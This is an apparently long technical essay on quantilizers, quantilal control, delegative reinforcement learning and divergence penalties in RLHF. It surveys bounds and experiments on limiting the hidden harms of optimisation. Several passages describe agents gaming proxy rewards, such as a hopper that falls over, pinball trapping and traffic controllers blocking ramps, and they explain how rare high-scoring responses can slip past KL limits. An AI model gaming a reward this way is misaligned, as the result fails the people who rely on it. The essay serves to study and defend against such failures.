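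Suppose a quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of 1,000 equally likely actions, ranked by explicit reward. Half of the 1,000 actions have a hidden effect of +M and half have −M, and the explicit reward is unrelated to the hidden effect. The top tenth then contains about fifty of each, and their average hidden effect will usually be within 0.2M of zero. The quantilizer therefore has no systematic tendency to do harm, although it has no guarantee against it.

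The danger comes from a ranking that favours the harmful actions. For example, if profits came largely at the expense of people whose losses U doesn't count, the most profitable plans would also tend to be the most harmful. I expect the danger to grow with the agent's ability to predict distant consequences, because its ranking can then depend on the same chains of events that produce the hidden effects. The ranking could also favour beneficial actions, but a worst-case guarantee has to hold even when it doesn't.

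A limit on hidden benefits is more plausible for a narrow task. Someone who schedules deliveries probably doesn't produce vast benefits that nobody has recorded. For an agent that works on its own across many kinds of task, large unrecorded benefits of ordinary human behaviour are much harder to rule out. If these benefits exist, the agent would have to avoid making them rarer, and neither U nor the ratio 1/q ensures that it does.

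### Between the guarantee and the result

Even when a guarantee holds, it gives only a lower bound on performance. A quantilizer's actual performance depends on how the hidden effects change towards the top of the ranking. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no small q will work, and the problem is in U. If only the very highest-scoring actions are harmful, q must be larger than their share of γ, but too large a q includes many mediocre actions.

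One variation would accept any action whose utility is within a fixed percentage of the maximum, however rare such actions are under γ. This excludes mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. In the trading example, an agent that accepted any plan within 50% of the maximum utility would always choose Dump.

Designers could instead change the task so that a safe action scores close to the maximum. They might ask an agent to make one paperclip, give it no credit for making more, and leave some steel and simple tools within reach. If one safe plan gets the maximum score, many slight variations on it probably do too, so a random choice among the top plans would often be safe. People still have to judge correctly that a safe plan exists, though this is fairly easy for a paperclip.

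### The experiments of 2017 and 2019

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, includes an early test of a quantilizing agent in a small grid world. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An agent trained to collect reward by trial and error with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent had a similar observed reward but a much higher true reward, and its results varied much more between runs.

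Adding goal tiles greatly improved the quantilizer's true reward but did not help Q-learning. We would expect the quantilizer's improvement from an agent that picks at random among the tiles that look good. Such an agent would settle on the corrupt tile half the time with one goal tile but only a fifth of the time with four, so its average true reward would rise from 0.45 to 0.72.

Carey then moved to harder tasks and used human demonstrations. The three tasks are modified versions of standard reinforcement learning environments. In each, the agent sees an explicit reward that differs from the true performance.

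| Task | Demonstrations | Explicit reward | True performance | What the reward-maximising agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: move a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance travelled plus time before the episode ends | Leaned forward and fell over |
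| Video Pinball: an Atari game | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations by playing the game. Carey and a student volunteer produced those for Hopper in about four hours. The separate counts for the two players add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from a public collection of human play.

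To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by explicit reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy all the players' moves in those demonstrations. In the text, q ranges from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

The quantilizers had higher true performance than the reward-maximising agent in all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat the imitator in Hopper, where larger values of q made little difference, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the reward-maximising agent but not of the imitator.

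Carey published the work at a 2019 ICLR workshop on safe machine learning. The posts listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, which run to 2025, include later theory, toy models and design proposals, but judging by their titles, none repeats these experiments. The results are best read as an early demonstration on small tasks.

### Why the task with a guarantee did not have the best result

The theorem gave the quantilizer a guarantee in only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there is a penalty and can never be positive. In Mountain Car and Hopper, hidden effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, so only exact imitation had a guarantee, although the quantilizer's best result was in Hopper.

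One reason is that the guarantee doesn't promise an improvement on imitation. Whether there is an improvement depends on whether the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward are also the better ones. In Hopper they were, because human players who leaned forward also tended to move well, so the top 1% by lean was a better set of examples. The reward-maximising agent found it could also lean by falling over, but players who were trying to move forward had little reason to do that.

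The number of examples matters as well. The top 1% of the demonstrations contains about 38 for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. Four games are very little data for training a deep network to play from screen images. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the explicit reward rose as q fell, as it should, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball. The pinball quantilizers apparently failed to reproduce the high scores of the games they copied, so their results provide little evidence about the theorem, which concerns an agent that samples exactly from the top fraction.

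The Hopper agent, the quantilizer with the best result, also departed from the theorem. The human players could push each of the robot's three joints forwards or backwards, or leave it alone. The trained agent predicted how likely each of these was and applied the average, such as a push at 30% of full strength. No player could have made that move, so its base probability is zero, and no version of the theorem covers the agent.

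All three agents also chose their moves one at a time, while the theorem treats a complete policy as a single action. An agent that copies each move nearly correctly can still drift, over hundreds of moves, into situations that the demonstrations never reached. The ratio for the whole policy can then be very large, even if the ratio for each move stays close to 1.

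## Repeated games and Markov decision processes: unknown costs with known dynamics

An agent that makes hundreds of moves can keep the quantilizer's bound by drawing a complete policy at the start, but ranking complete policies is usually impractical. Quantilizing each move separately is easier, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of moves. If each of T moves can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, the whole sequence can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely.

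### Choosing one move at a time

Suppose a trading desk places either a cautious or a bold order every morning. Its human traders choose each half the time, and bold orders earn more. An agent that quantilizes each morning's choice with q = 0.5 always places the bold order, which makes it twice as likely as the traders to do so on any given morning. Over ten mornings, the traders have a 1 in 1,024 chance of placing only bold orders, while the agent is certain to. If ten bold orders in a row exhaust the firm's credit, and nothing else the traders do is harmful, the agent's expected cost is 1,024 times theirs. With q = 0.01 and a hundred moves, the ratio could reach 10^200.

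The desk could instead rank all 1,024 possible fortnights by profit and draw one from the best half. The ratio for the whole fortnight is then at most 2, and this agent places about 6.2 bold orders on average, compared with the traders' 5. An agent that decides each morning separately can keep the total ratio at 2 only by using a q of 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.93, every day. It then places about 5.4 bold orders on average, fewer than the agent that chooses the whole fortnight at once under the same limit on harm.

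Taylor compares quantilizing two games separately with quantilizing them jointly. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points, and the base distribution γ is uniform. With q = 0.125, an agent that quantilizes the games separately always names two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes them jointly draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875. Such pairs have probability 1/64 under γ, and the separate agent always picks one, so its expected cost is 64 times that of γ. The joint agent picks one with probability 1/8, so its expected cost is 8 times that of γ. The joint agent averages 1.67 points in total, compared with 1.875 for the separate agent.

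### When harms add up

Separate quantilizing is safe if the harm of a sequence is just the sum of the harms of its moves:

c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂).

This is Taylor's additive cost assumption. Under it, each move's expected cost is at most 1/q times its expected cost under γ, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the total under γ, however many moves there are. On the trading desk, the assumption would mean that each bold order does the same harm whatever happens on other days. The agent places ten bold orders where the traders place five, so it does twice the harm.

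The exhausted credit line breaks this assumption, and Taylor gives a much more extreme case. A trading system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The system could time its sales so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI. Every trade in this sequence has a ratio of 2, so under the additive assumption the system is at most twice as costly as random trading. But the ratio for the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000.

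Taylor points out that separate quantilizing wouldn't produce this file, since it chooses each trade for that trade's own profit. She objects to the assumption because it would certify an agent that did produce the file. She asks whether an intermediate condition on costs might permit ordinary separate quantilizing but forbid the agent that writes the program.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, worked on a more general setting, in which one move can affect what is possible later. A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the process is in some state and the agent makes a move. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the move. These transition probabilities are the world dynamics. A finite process has finitely many states and moves, and each state s has a reward R(s). Later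 steps usually count for less, with step n given weight (1 − λ)λⁿ for a discount factor λ between 0 and 1.

The weights add up to 1, so each policy π spends a share Z_π(s) of the weighted time in each state s. The policy's expected reward is then Σ_s Z_π(s) R(s).

In Kosoy's problem, the agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. It doesn't know the penalty P(s), a harm of zero or more that the process incurs whenever it is in state s. It does know that under a reference policy σ the average penalty, Σ Z_σ(s) P(s), is at most 1. A positive number η converts penalties into units of reward, so the reference policy does hidden harm of at most η on average, and η has the role that the base cost k had for a single choice. The agent's problem is to

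choose π to maximise the minimum over P of Σ Z_π(s) [R(s) − ηP(s)].

This is a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. As in Taylor's problem, the opponent does best by putting all the harm where the ratio is largest, so the agent can guarantee

(expected reward) − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

The ratio now compares time spent in states rather than probabilities of actions. If a policy visits a state that the reference policy never visits, the ratio is infinite and the policy has no guarantee. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it solves the problem.

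If an agent could divide its time freely among the states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, which draws from the top fraction of Z_σ ranked by reward. The transition probabilities usually prevent this, because the agent has to pass through some states to reach others.

### A delivery van

Suppose a van spends each hour at the depot, on the main road or on a forest track. After an hour out, it always returns to the depot, where it can also wait. An hour at the depot earns 0, an hour on the road earns 4 and an hour on the track earns 8. At the depot, the human drivers wait a third of the time, take the road half the time and take the track a sixth of the time. If λ is very close to 1, Z is the long-run share of time spent in each place. For the drivers, this is 0.6 at the depot, 0.3 on the road and 0.1 on the track. Let η = 1.

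| Policy when at the depot | Depot | Road | Track | Expected reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the drivers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Always take the road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Always take the track | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Road ¾, track ¼ | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last policy is the quantilal one. It stops waiting at the depot but keeps the drivers' three-to-one preference for the road. No policy guarantees more, because the opponent can set a penalty of 1.5 on the road and 5.5 on the track. The drivers' average penalty is then 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, which the problem permits. With these penalties, an hour on either route is worth 2.5, and since the van can be out at most half the time, it can't average more than 1.25. An ordinary quantilizer over the three places would spend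 no time at the depot and guarantee 2.5, but the van must be at the depot at least half the time.

The solution changes with η, much as the best q changed with k for a single choice. The van should always take the track if η is below 0.4 and imitate the drivers if η is above 2.

The van's ratio stays at 1.25 however many days it drives, but the probability ratio for its sequence of moves grows. Each time the van is at the depot, each route is 1.5 times as likely as under the drivers' policy, so after ten departures without a rest the ratio is about 58. A penalty on states leaves out harm that depends on the sequence, such as an engine that fails after ten trips without a rest. To include such harm, the designers would have to add the engine's condition to the state, which increases the number of states.

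The same treatment partly answers Taylor's question about her trading example. If the state includes the contents of the other computer's file, traders who buy and sell at random almost never reach the dangerous file, so a policy that writes it has an enormous ratio. Separate moves that leave the file harmless don't produce such a ratio. But the file has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, and no computer could work through that many states.

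### Computing the policy

For processes of moderate size, computing a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. Kosoy proved that some quantilal policy is always Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and the time. With the discounting described above, some quantilal policy is also stationary, meaning it doesn't depend on the time either. Ordinary optimal policies have both properties and can also be deterministic, but quantilal policies generally have to randomize, as the van example shows. The best policy also depends on the starting state, which affects how much time the reference policy spends in other states.

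Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gave a linear program that finds the solution. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints, and algorithms can solve one in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Here the unknowns are the share of time φ(s, m) that the agent spends in state s making move m, along with the guaranteed value v. The constraints are:

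- no share is negative, and all the shares add up to 1;
- the time spent in each state equals what the start and the transitions into that state supply;
- the agent spends no time in a state that the reference policy never visits;
- for every other state s, v is at most the expected reward minus η/Z_σ(s) times the agent's share of time in s.

The last line covers the opponent's possible choices, one state at a time. After solving for the largest v, the agent makes move m in state s with probability φ(s, m) divided by the total time in s. This method computes the policy exactly if all inputs are rational numbers, while an earlier method of Kosoy's only approximated it to any desired accuracy.

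### An error in the transitions

The linear program uses the transition probabilities to calculate how much time the agent will spend in each state. If those probabilities are wrong, the ratio it computes is wrong too. Suppose the van can reach the forest track by a bridge or by a ford. The drivers always use the bridge, but the designers' model treats the two moves as identical, with both leading to the track, so the van may use the ford. If the ford sometimes leaves the van in the river, the van ends up in a state the drivers never visit, where the penalty can be anything.

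Taylor's original quantilizer avoids this failure. Applied to whole policies, it compares their probabilities regardless of where they lead, so it can't use the ford if the drivers never would. Kosoy's method limits harm over any number of steps without the huge probability ratios of whole sequences, but it relies on a correct model of the dynamics, so its guarantee covers only an unknown penalty function.

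### Learning the dynamics by exploring

An agent might instead learn the transitions as it goes, like the quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. That agent moves at random until it has visited every state and learned the observed reward of each. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

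In this setting, true and observed rewards are between 0 and 1 and may differ in at most m of the N states. Without a limit on how many states can have corrupt rewards, every agent's worst-case regret would be at least half of the worst possible regret. Regret is the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true rewards and the dynamics.

The paper also assumes that good states are common, meaning that for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of at least δ. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most (m/N)/(1 − δ). This has the same form as k/q, with a uniform base distribution over states, a cost of 1 for a corrupt state, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states meeting the threshold. Setting δ to 1 − √(m/N) gives the best bound, an average regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06.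 An agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Randomising over states rather than moves can make an agent less likely to end up in a corrupt state. Suppose one move leads to a good state, and 99 others lead to a single corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that randomises over moves nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomises over the two states has an even chance of avoiding it. This advantage depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If they described the corrupt state as 99 separate states, m would be 99 and the advantage would disappear.

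The agent doesn't need to know the transitions in advance, but the theorem places strong restrictions on them. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent, and every state must have an action that keeps the agent there. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition seldom holds outside toy problems.

A more general version of the agent doesn't need the staying move. It looks for policies that draw their reward from separate groups of states, because if it simply sampled from high-reward policies, many of them might collect their reward from the same corrupt state. It then picks each policy with a probability proportional to the size of its group. The bound becomes weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and the procedure is meant only for theoretical purposes.

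This version still requires every stationary policy to settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. A trap that some policies can avoid violates this condition, because a policy that avoids the trap from outside can't leave if it starts inside. Exploration could be fatal in such a process, since an agent that tries everything will eventually enter the trap.

### Traps and an advisor

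A trap is a state that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two environments. In the first, move *a* earns 1 every round, but making move *b* even once leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In the second, the effects of the two moves are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking a permanent loss of reward on its first move, so no algorithm does well in both.

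Most theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring disasters from earlier episodes. Kosoy observes that neither approach suits an agent that controls a spacecraft or helps with surgery, if a simulation can't reproduce all the relevant details.

Her solution is to add an advisor, who might be a human operator. In each round the agent either moves or delegates the move to the advisor and watches the result. The agent knows the rewards but is unsure which of a finite number of hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes both the transition probabilities and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never makes a move that loses long-run value, and so never enters a trap. It must also have some minimum probability, in every state, of making a move that is optimal in the long run.

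The algorithm works in intervals. At the start of each one, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each move, the agent delegates to the advisor if any hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the advisor would never make that move. It discards hypotheses that have become sufficiently improbable.

Kosoy proves that as the agent plans further ahead, its average regret goes to zero and it delegates more and more rarely. Making the planning horizon 16 times as long halves the regret bound and only doubles the limit on the number of delegations. The regret bound gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows, and the theorem covers only finite processes.

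In this guarantee the dynamics are unknown and the reward is given, which is the reverse of quantilal control. In an earlier version, only the advisor could see the reward, and the advisor had to prefer the optimal move to every other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that the agent now sees the reward because this allows a weaker assumption about the advisor.

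An error in the reward can sometimes be treated as a problem about dynamics. In a discussion of this work, Kosoy suggested treating any state with a corrupt reward as an inescapable state with zero reward. The agent then avoids it as it would any trap, provided the advisor's moves never lead there from an uncorrupted state. A critic doubted that this was much progress if the advisor had to avoid every state where the reward could go wrong. The critic also imagined an agent building a complicated gadget that the advisor doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that a careful advisor would not build things they didn't understand, so the agent would not either.

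### The plan to combine the two

The requirement that the advisor never enters a trap is very strict. Suppose a human driver takes the ford once in a billion trips, and the ford is a trap. The algorithm only checks whether the advisor's probability for a move is above zero, so it can count the ford as safe and take it whenever its current hypothesis recommends it. The theorem doesn't apply to such a driver, and nothing in the algorithm keeps the agent's chance of disaster close to the driver's.

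If an agent quantilizes whole policies, Taylor's quantilizer theorem already limits the risk of falling into a trap, because this is a harm that the reference policy seldom causes. The theorem does not establish how well such an agent can learn.

Kosoy set out a plan for this when she introduced quantilal control. She believed that quantilization could deal with traps "to some extent" if the reference policy was known in advance to have only a small probability of falling into one. The advisor in delegative reinforcement learning would supply the reference policy, and the agent would learn it by watching. The advisor would no longer have to be sane, but the theorem would compare the agent with the best guaranteed value from quantilal control instead of the true optimum, and the regret would include a term proportional to how often the advisor falls into traps.

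Learning the reference policy adds another difficulty, because limiting the ratio to an estimate of someone's behaviour doesn't limit the ratio to the behaviour itself. The driver may never use the ford, while a cautious statistical model of the driver gives it a small probability, so a policy can stay within the limit relative to the model and still sometimes use the ford. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a related limit, on the average logarithm of the ratio, can become unreliable when the trusted policy is a learned prediction like this.

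Kosoy doesn't appear to have published the combined theorem. The paper on delegative reinforcement learning, which MIRI announced in April 2019, kept the strict condition on the advisor. In the discussion with her critic, Kosoy still described a low rate of falling into traps as something for a better version of the formalism, in which the agent's policy would stay close to the advisor's under a measure like the largest probability ratio. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview of the research programme, instead presents an alignment proposal based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, one of a family of methods related to credal sets. Kosoy has since co-written a paper on repeated decisions in which each model assigns a convex set of probability distributions to every decision.

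## Penalties used in training: which cost functions a weaker limit covers

Developers of language models already try to keep an optimised system close to a trusted one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This score is the utility U, and it contains errors that training can exploit. To limit this, developers penalise the language model for moving away from a base model, usually the version from before this stage. An action here is a complete response, and γ is the base model's distribution over responses.

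The usual penalty is on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls a widely adopted strategy against reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio:

KL = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/γ(a)].

KL divergence is an average of log ratios, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Developers can estimate this average from a sample of responses, but a sample may miss the response with the largest ratio. The average can stay small even when the ratio for one response is very large, so a KL limit covers fewer cost functions than a quantilizer's cap on the ratio does.

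### A one-in-a-billion response

Suppose one response has a base probability of 10⁻⁹ and a cost of 10⁹, and all others are harmless. The base cost is then 1. Now suppose training raises the probability of this response to 0.01 and scales down the others evenly. The KL divergence is

0.01 × log(10⁷) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The expected cost is 0.01 × 10⁹, or ten million. A 0.1-quantilizer can make the response at most ten times as likely as the base model does, so its expected cost is at most 10.

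A moderate reward can produce this outcome. If the penalty is β per nat, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to γ(a) e^(U(a)/β). With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1.61 more than all the others rises in probability from one in a billion to about one in a hundred.

### Three limits and the costs they cover

Let r(a) = P(a)/γ(a) be the ratio of the agent's probability of taking action a to the base distribution's. The agent's expected cost is Σ γ(a) r(a) c(a), so it depends on how large r is for the actions where c is large. A quantilizer keeps r(a) ≤ 1/q for every action, which limits its expected cost to k/q for any non-negative cost function whose mean under the base distribution is at most a finite k.

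A weaker limit applies to the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the ratio from 1:

χ² = Σ γ(a) [r(a) − 1]².

Suppose the base cost is exactly k. The average of r(a) − 1 under γ is zero, so subtracting k from every cost doesn't change the sum, and the agent's expected cost exceeds k by Σ γ(a) [r(a) − 1] [c(a) − k]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of χ² times the variance of c under γ. Therefore

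expected cost ≤ k + √(χ² × variance of c under γ).

This bound requires a limit on the base variance, as well as on the base mean.

For KL divergence, the corresponding result is the Donsker-Varadhan bound. For every t > 0,

expected cost ≤ [KL + log Σ γ(a) e^(t c(a))] / t.

The bound follows from comparing the agent's distribution with the one proportional to γ(a) e^(t c(a)). The agent's KL divergence from this second distribution equals KL − t × (expected cost) + log Σ γ(a) e^(t c(a)). KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the bound. If the sum inside the logarithm, called an exponential moment, is infinite for every t > 0, the bound gives no limit.

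Every 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of at most 10, a χ² of at most 9, and a KL divergence of at most log 10 (about 2.3 nats), so we can compare the three limits at these levels. The table gives the highest expected cost any agent can have within each limit. All three cost functions have a base mean of 1.

| Limit | Thin tail: chance of a cost above x is e^(−x) | Heavier tail: chance is e^(−√(2x)) | One response in a billion costs 10⁹ |
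|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 10 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| χ² at most 9 | 3.6 | 7.7 | About 95,000 |
| KL at most 2.3 nats | 4.9 | No limit | About 130 million |

The choice of limit hardly matters for the thin tail. The heavier tail has a variance of 5 but no finite exponential moment, so χ² covers it and KL does not. If the chance of a cost above x fell only as fast as x^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite, and only the ratio cap would give a bound. The rare response has a finite variance and a finite exponential moment, but both are so large that the bounds are of little use.

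We can read a penalty in the same way as a limit. Taylor's worst-case problem leads to subtracting k times the largest ratio from expected utility. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that KL penalties, and the wider family of α-divergence penalties, also correspond to an opponent who changes the reward within a permitted set. For a KL penalty of β per nat, the Donsker-Varadhan bound implies that the opponent may choose any c, including negative values, for which Σ γ(a) e^(c(a)/β) is at most 1. For the rare response, even bringing this sum down to 2 takes a β of about 48 million, which in practice would stop training from changing the model at all.

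### From exponential weights to a quantilizer

The three limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

[1/(α − 1)] log Σ γ(a) r(a)^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a limit of each order. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to take only top-scoring actions, the policy drops every action whose utility is below some threshold. Each remaining action gets a probability proportional to its base probability times its excess utility over the threshold raised to the power 1/(α − 1).

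An action that exceeds the threshold by twice as much as another gets twice the ratio at order 2, but only about 7% more at order 11. As the order grows, the power approaches zero, so all actions above the threshold get the same ratio and the policy becomes a quantilizer. Under a KL limit, the ratio grows exponentially with utility, so a single response whose utility is badly overestimated can receive most of the probability.

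### Choosing the best of n samples

Many developers improve responses without further training by using best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. This method has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return an action a only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most nγ(a), or n times the base model's probability. The expected cost is therefore at most nk.

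If no single response is very likely, the ratio for a response at percentile v of the base model's scores is n v^(n−1), which reaches n only at v = 1. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from this density. For n = 2, the divergence is about 0.19 nats, more than the 0.15 nats in the rare-response example. But best-of-two can at most double the expected cost, while the policy in that example multiplied it by ten million.

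A quantilizer still gives a better guarantee under the same cap. In the four-plan trading example, best-of-five has an expected utility of 4.67 and a largest ratio of 4.5. With a base cost of 0.5, it guarantees 2.4, compared with 3.0 for the 0.2-quantilizer, because it sometimes draws nothing better than Trade or Hold. But best-of-five needs exactly five draws and no estimate of a threshold.

The bound also doesn't imply that a larger n is better. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under γ is ε, the selected response is overrated by at most √n × ε on average, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε, so the loss can grow in proportion to √n.

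### Errors with heavy tails

The middle column of the table is an instance of a general result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the effect of heavy tails on RLHF. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error. A large positive X is a hidden cost in the sense used here, because the reward then overstates the response's value.

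Their first theorem is that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. Such a policy raises the chance of rewards above some large value x to m/x, which adds about m to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly m/x times the logarithm of how rare such rewards were under the base model. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as x grows. If the heavy tail comes from the error and V is light-tailed, the true utility of these policies ends up no better than the base model's. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart.

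If the reward model's error X and the true utility V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, since the features that fool a reward model may also affect a response's real quality.

They then measured the tails of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B with Starling alone. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these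 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and an average reward less than 0.03 higher. Ordinary optimisation could increase the reward far more for the same divergence.

So the two models gave no sign of the problem, but this is weak evidence about later reward models or about rewards that come from the world, such as profits. A model with a limited context length has finitely many inputs, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a bounded cost can still be far too large for a KL limit to control, as the rare response shows.

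Kwa and his co-authors point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. However, it wouldn't protect against a rare, very harmful response. Capping the reward U doesn't limit harm to the true utility V, so a response with an ordinary score can still do harm of 10⁹. Their theorem assumes that V is light-tailed, so the catastrophe it describes is only that training fails to improve V.

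### Correlated rewards and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that a flawed reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits, which is something designers might actually know. For instance, a traffic controller might be rewarded for average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Optimising speed alone breaks this correlation. In a simulator, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

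Let ΔU and ΔV be the improvements over the base policy in the stated and the true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Their theorem is that

ΔV ≥ (1/ρ) [ΔU − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, much as Kosoy's method compares time spent in states. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and ΔU = 1.2. If χ² = 2, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.44 standard deviations. If χ² = 10, the bound falls to −0.87, so the policy might be worse than the base.

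Penalties were tested in four simulated tasks and on a language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on moves | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
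| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on moves | 16.94 |

In the insulin task, nearly all the gain comes from penalising visits instead of moves, because slightly smaller doses at each step lead to blood sugar levels that the base policy never produces. Changing from KL to χ² matters most in the grid world. For the language model, it makes a difference of 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs. The comparison also favours every penalty, since choosing its best strength requires seeing the true reward.

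Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the worst true reward that the correlation permits, given a fixed mean and variance under the base policy. In the same units, their answer is

ΔV ≥ ρΔU − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − ΔU²).

In the example with χ² = 2, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.44 to 0.51. The gain comes from subtracting ΔU², the part of the divergence that an improvement of this size requires anyway. They report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's method in all five of their environments. They also observe that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad. The bound therefore holds only for policies that avoid those states, just as a quantilizer must avoid actions with a base probability of zero.

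*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to derive a limit on how much a trained model's true reward can change if developers replace one reward model with another. The limit is again a standard deviation multiplied by a distance, here the standard deviation of the true reward under the base model and the distance between the two sets of probability ratios.

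### Tests of stricter penalties in 2026

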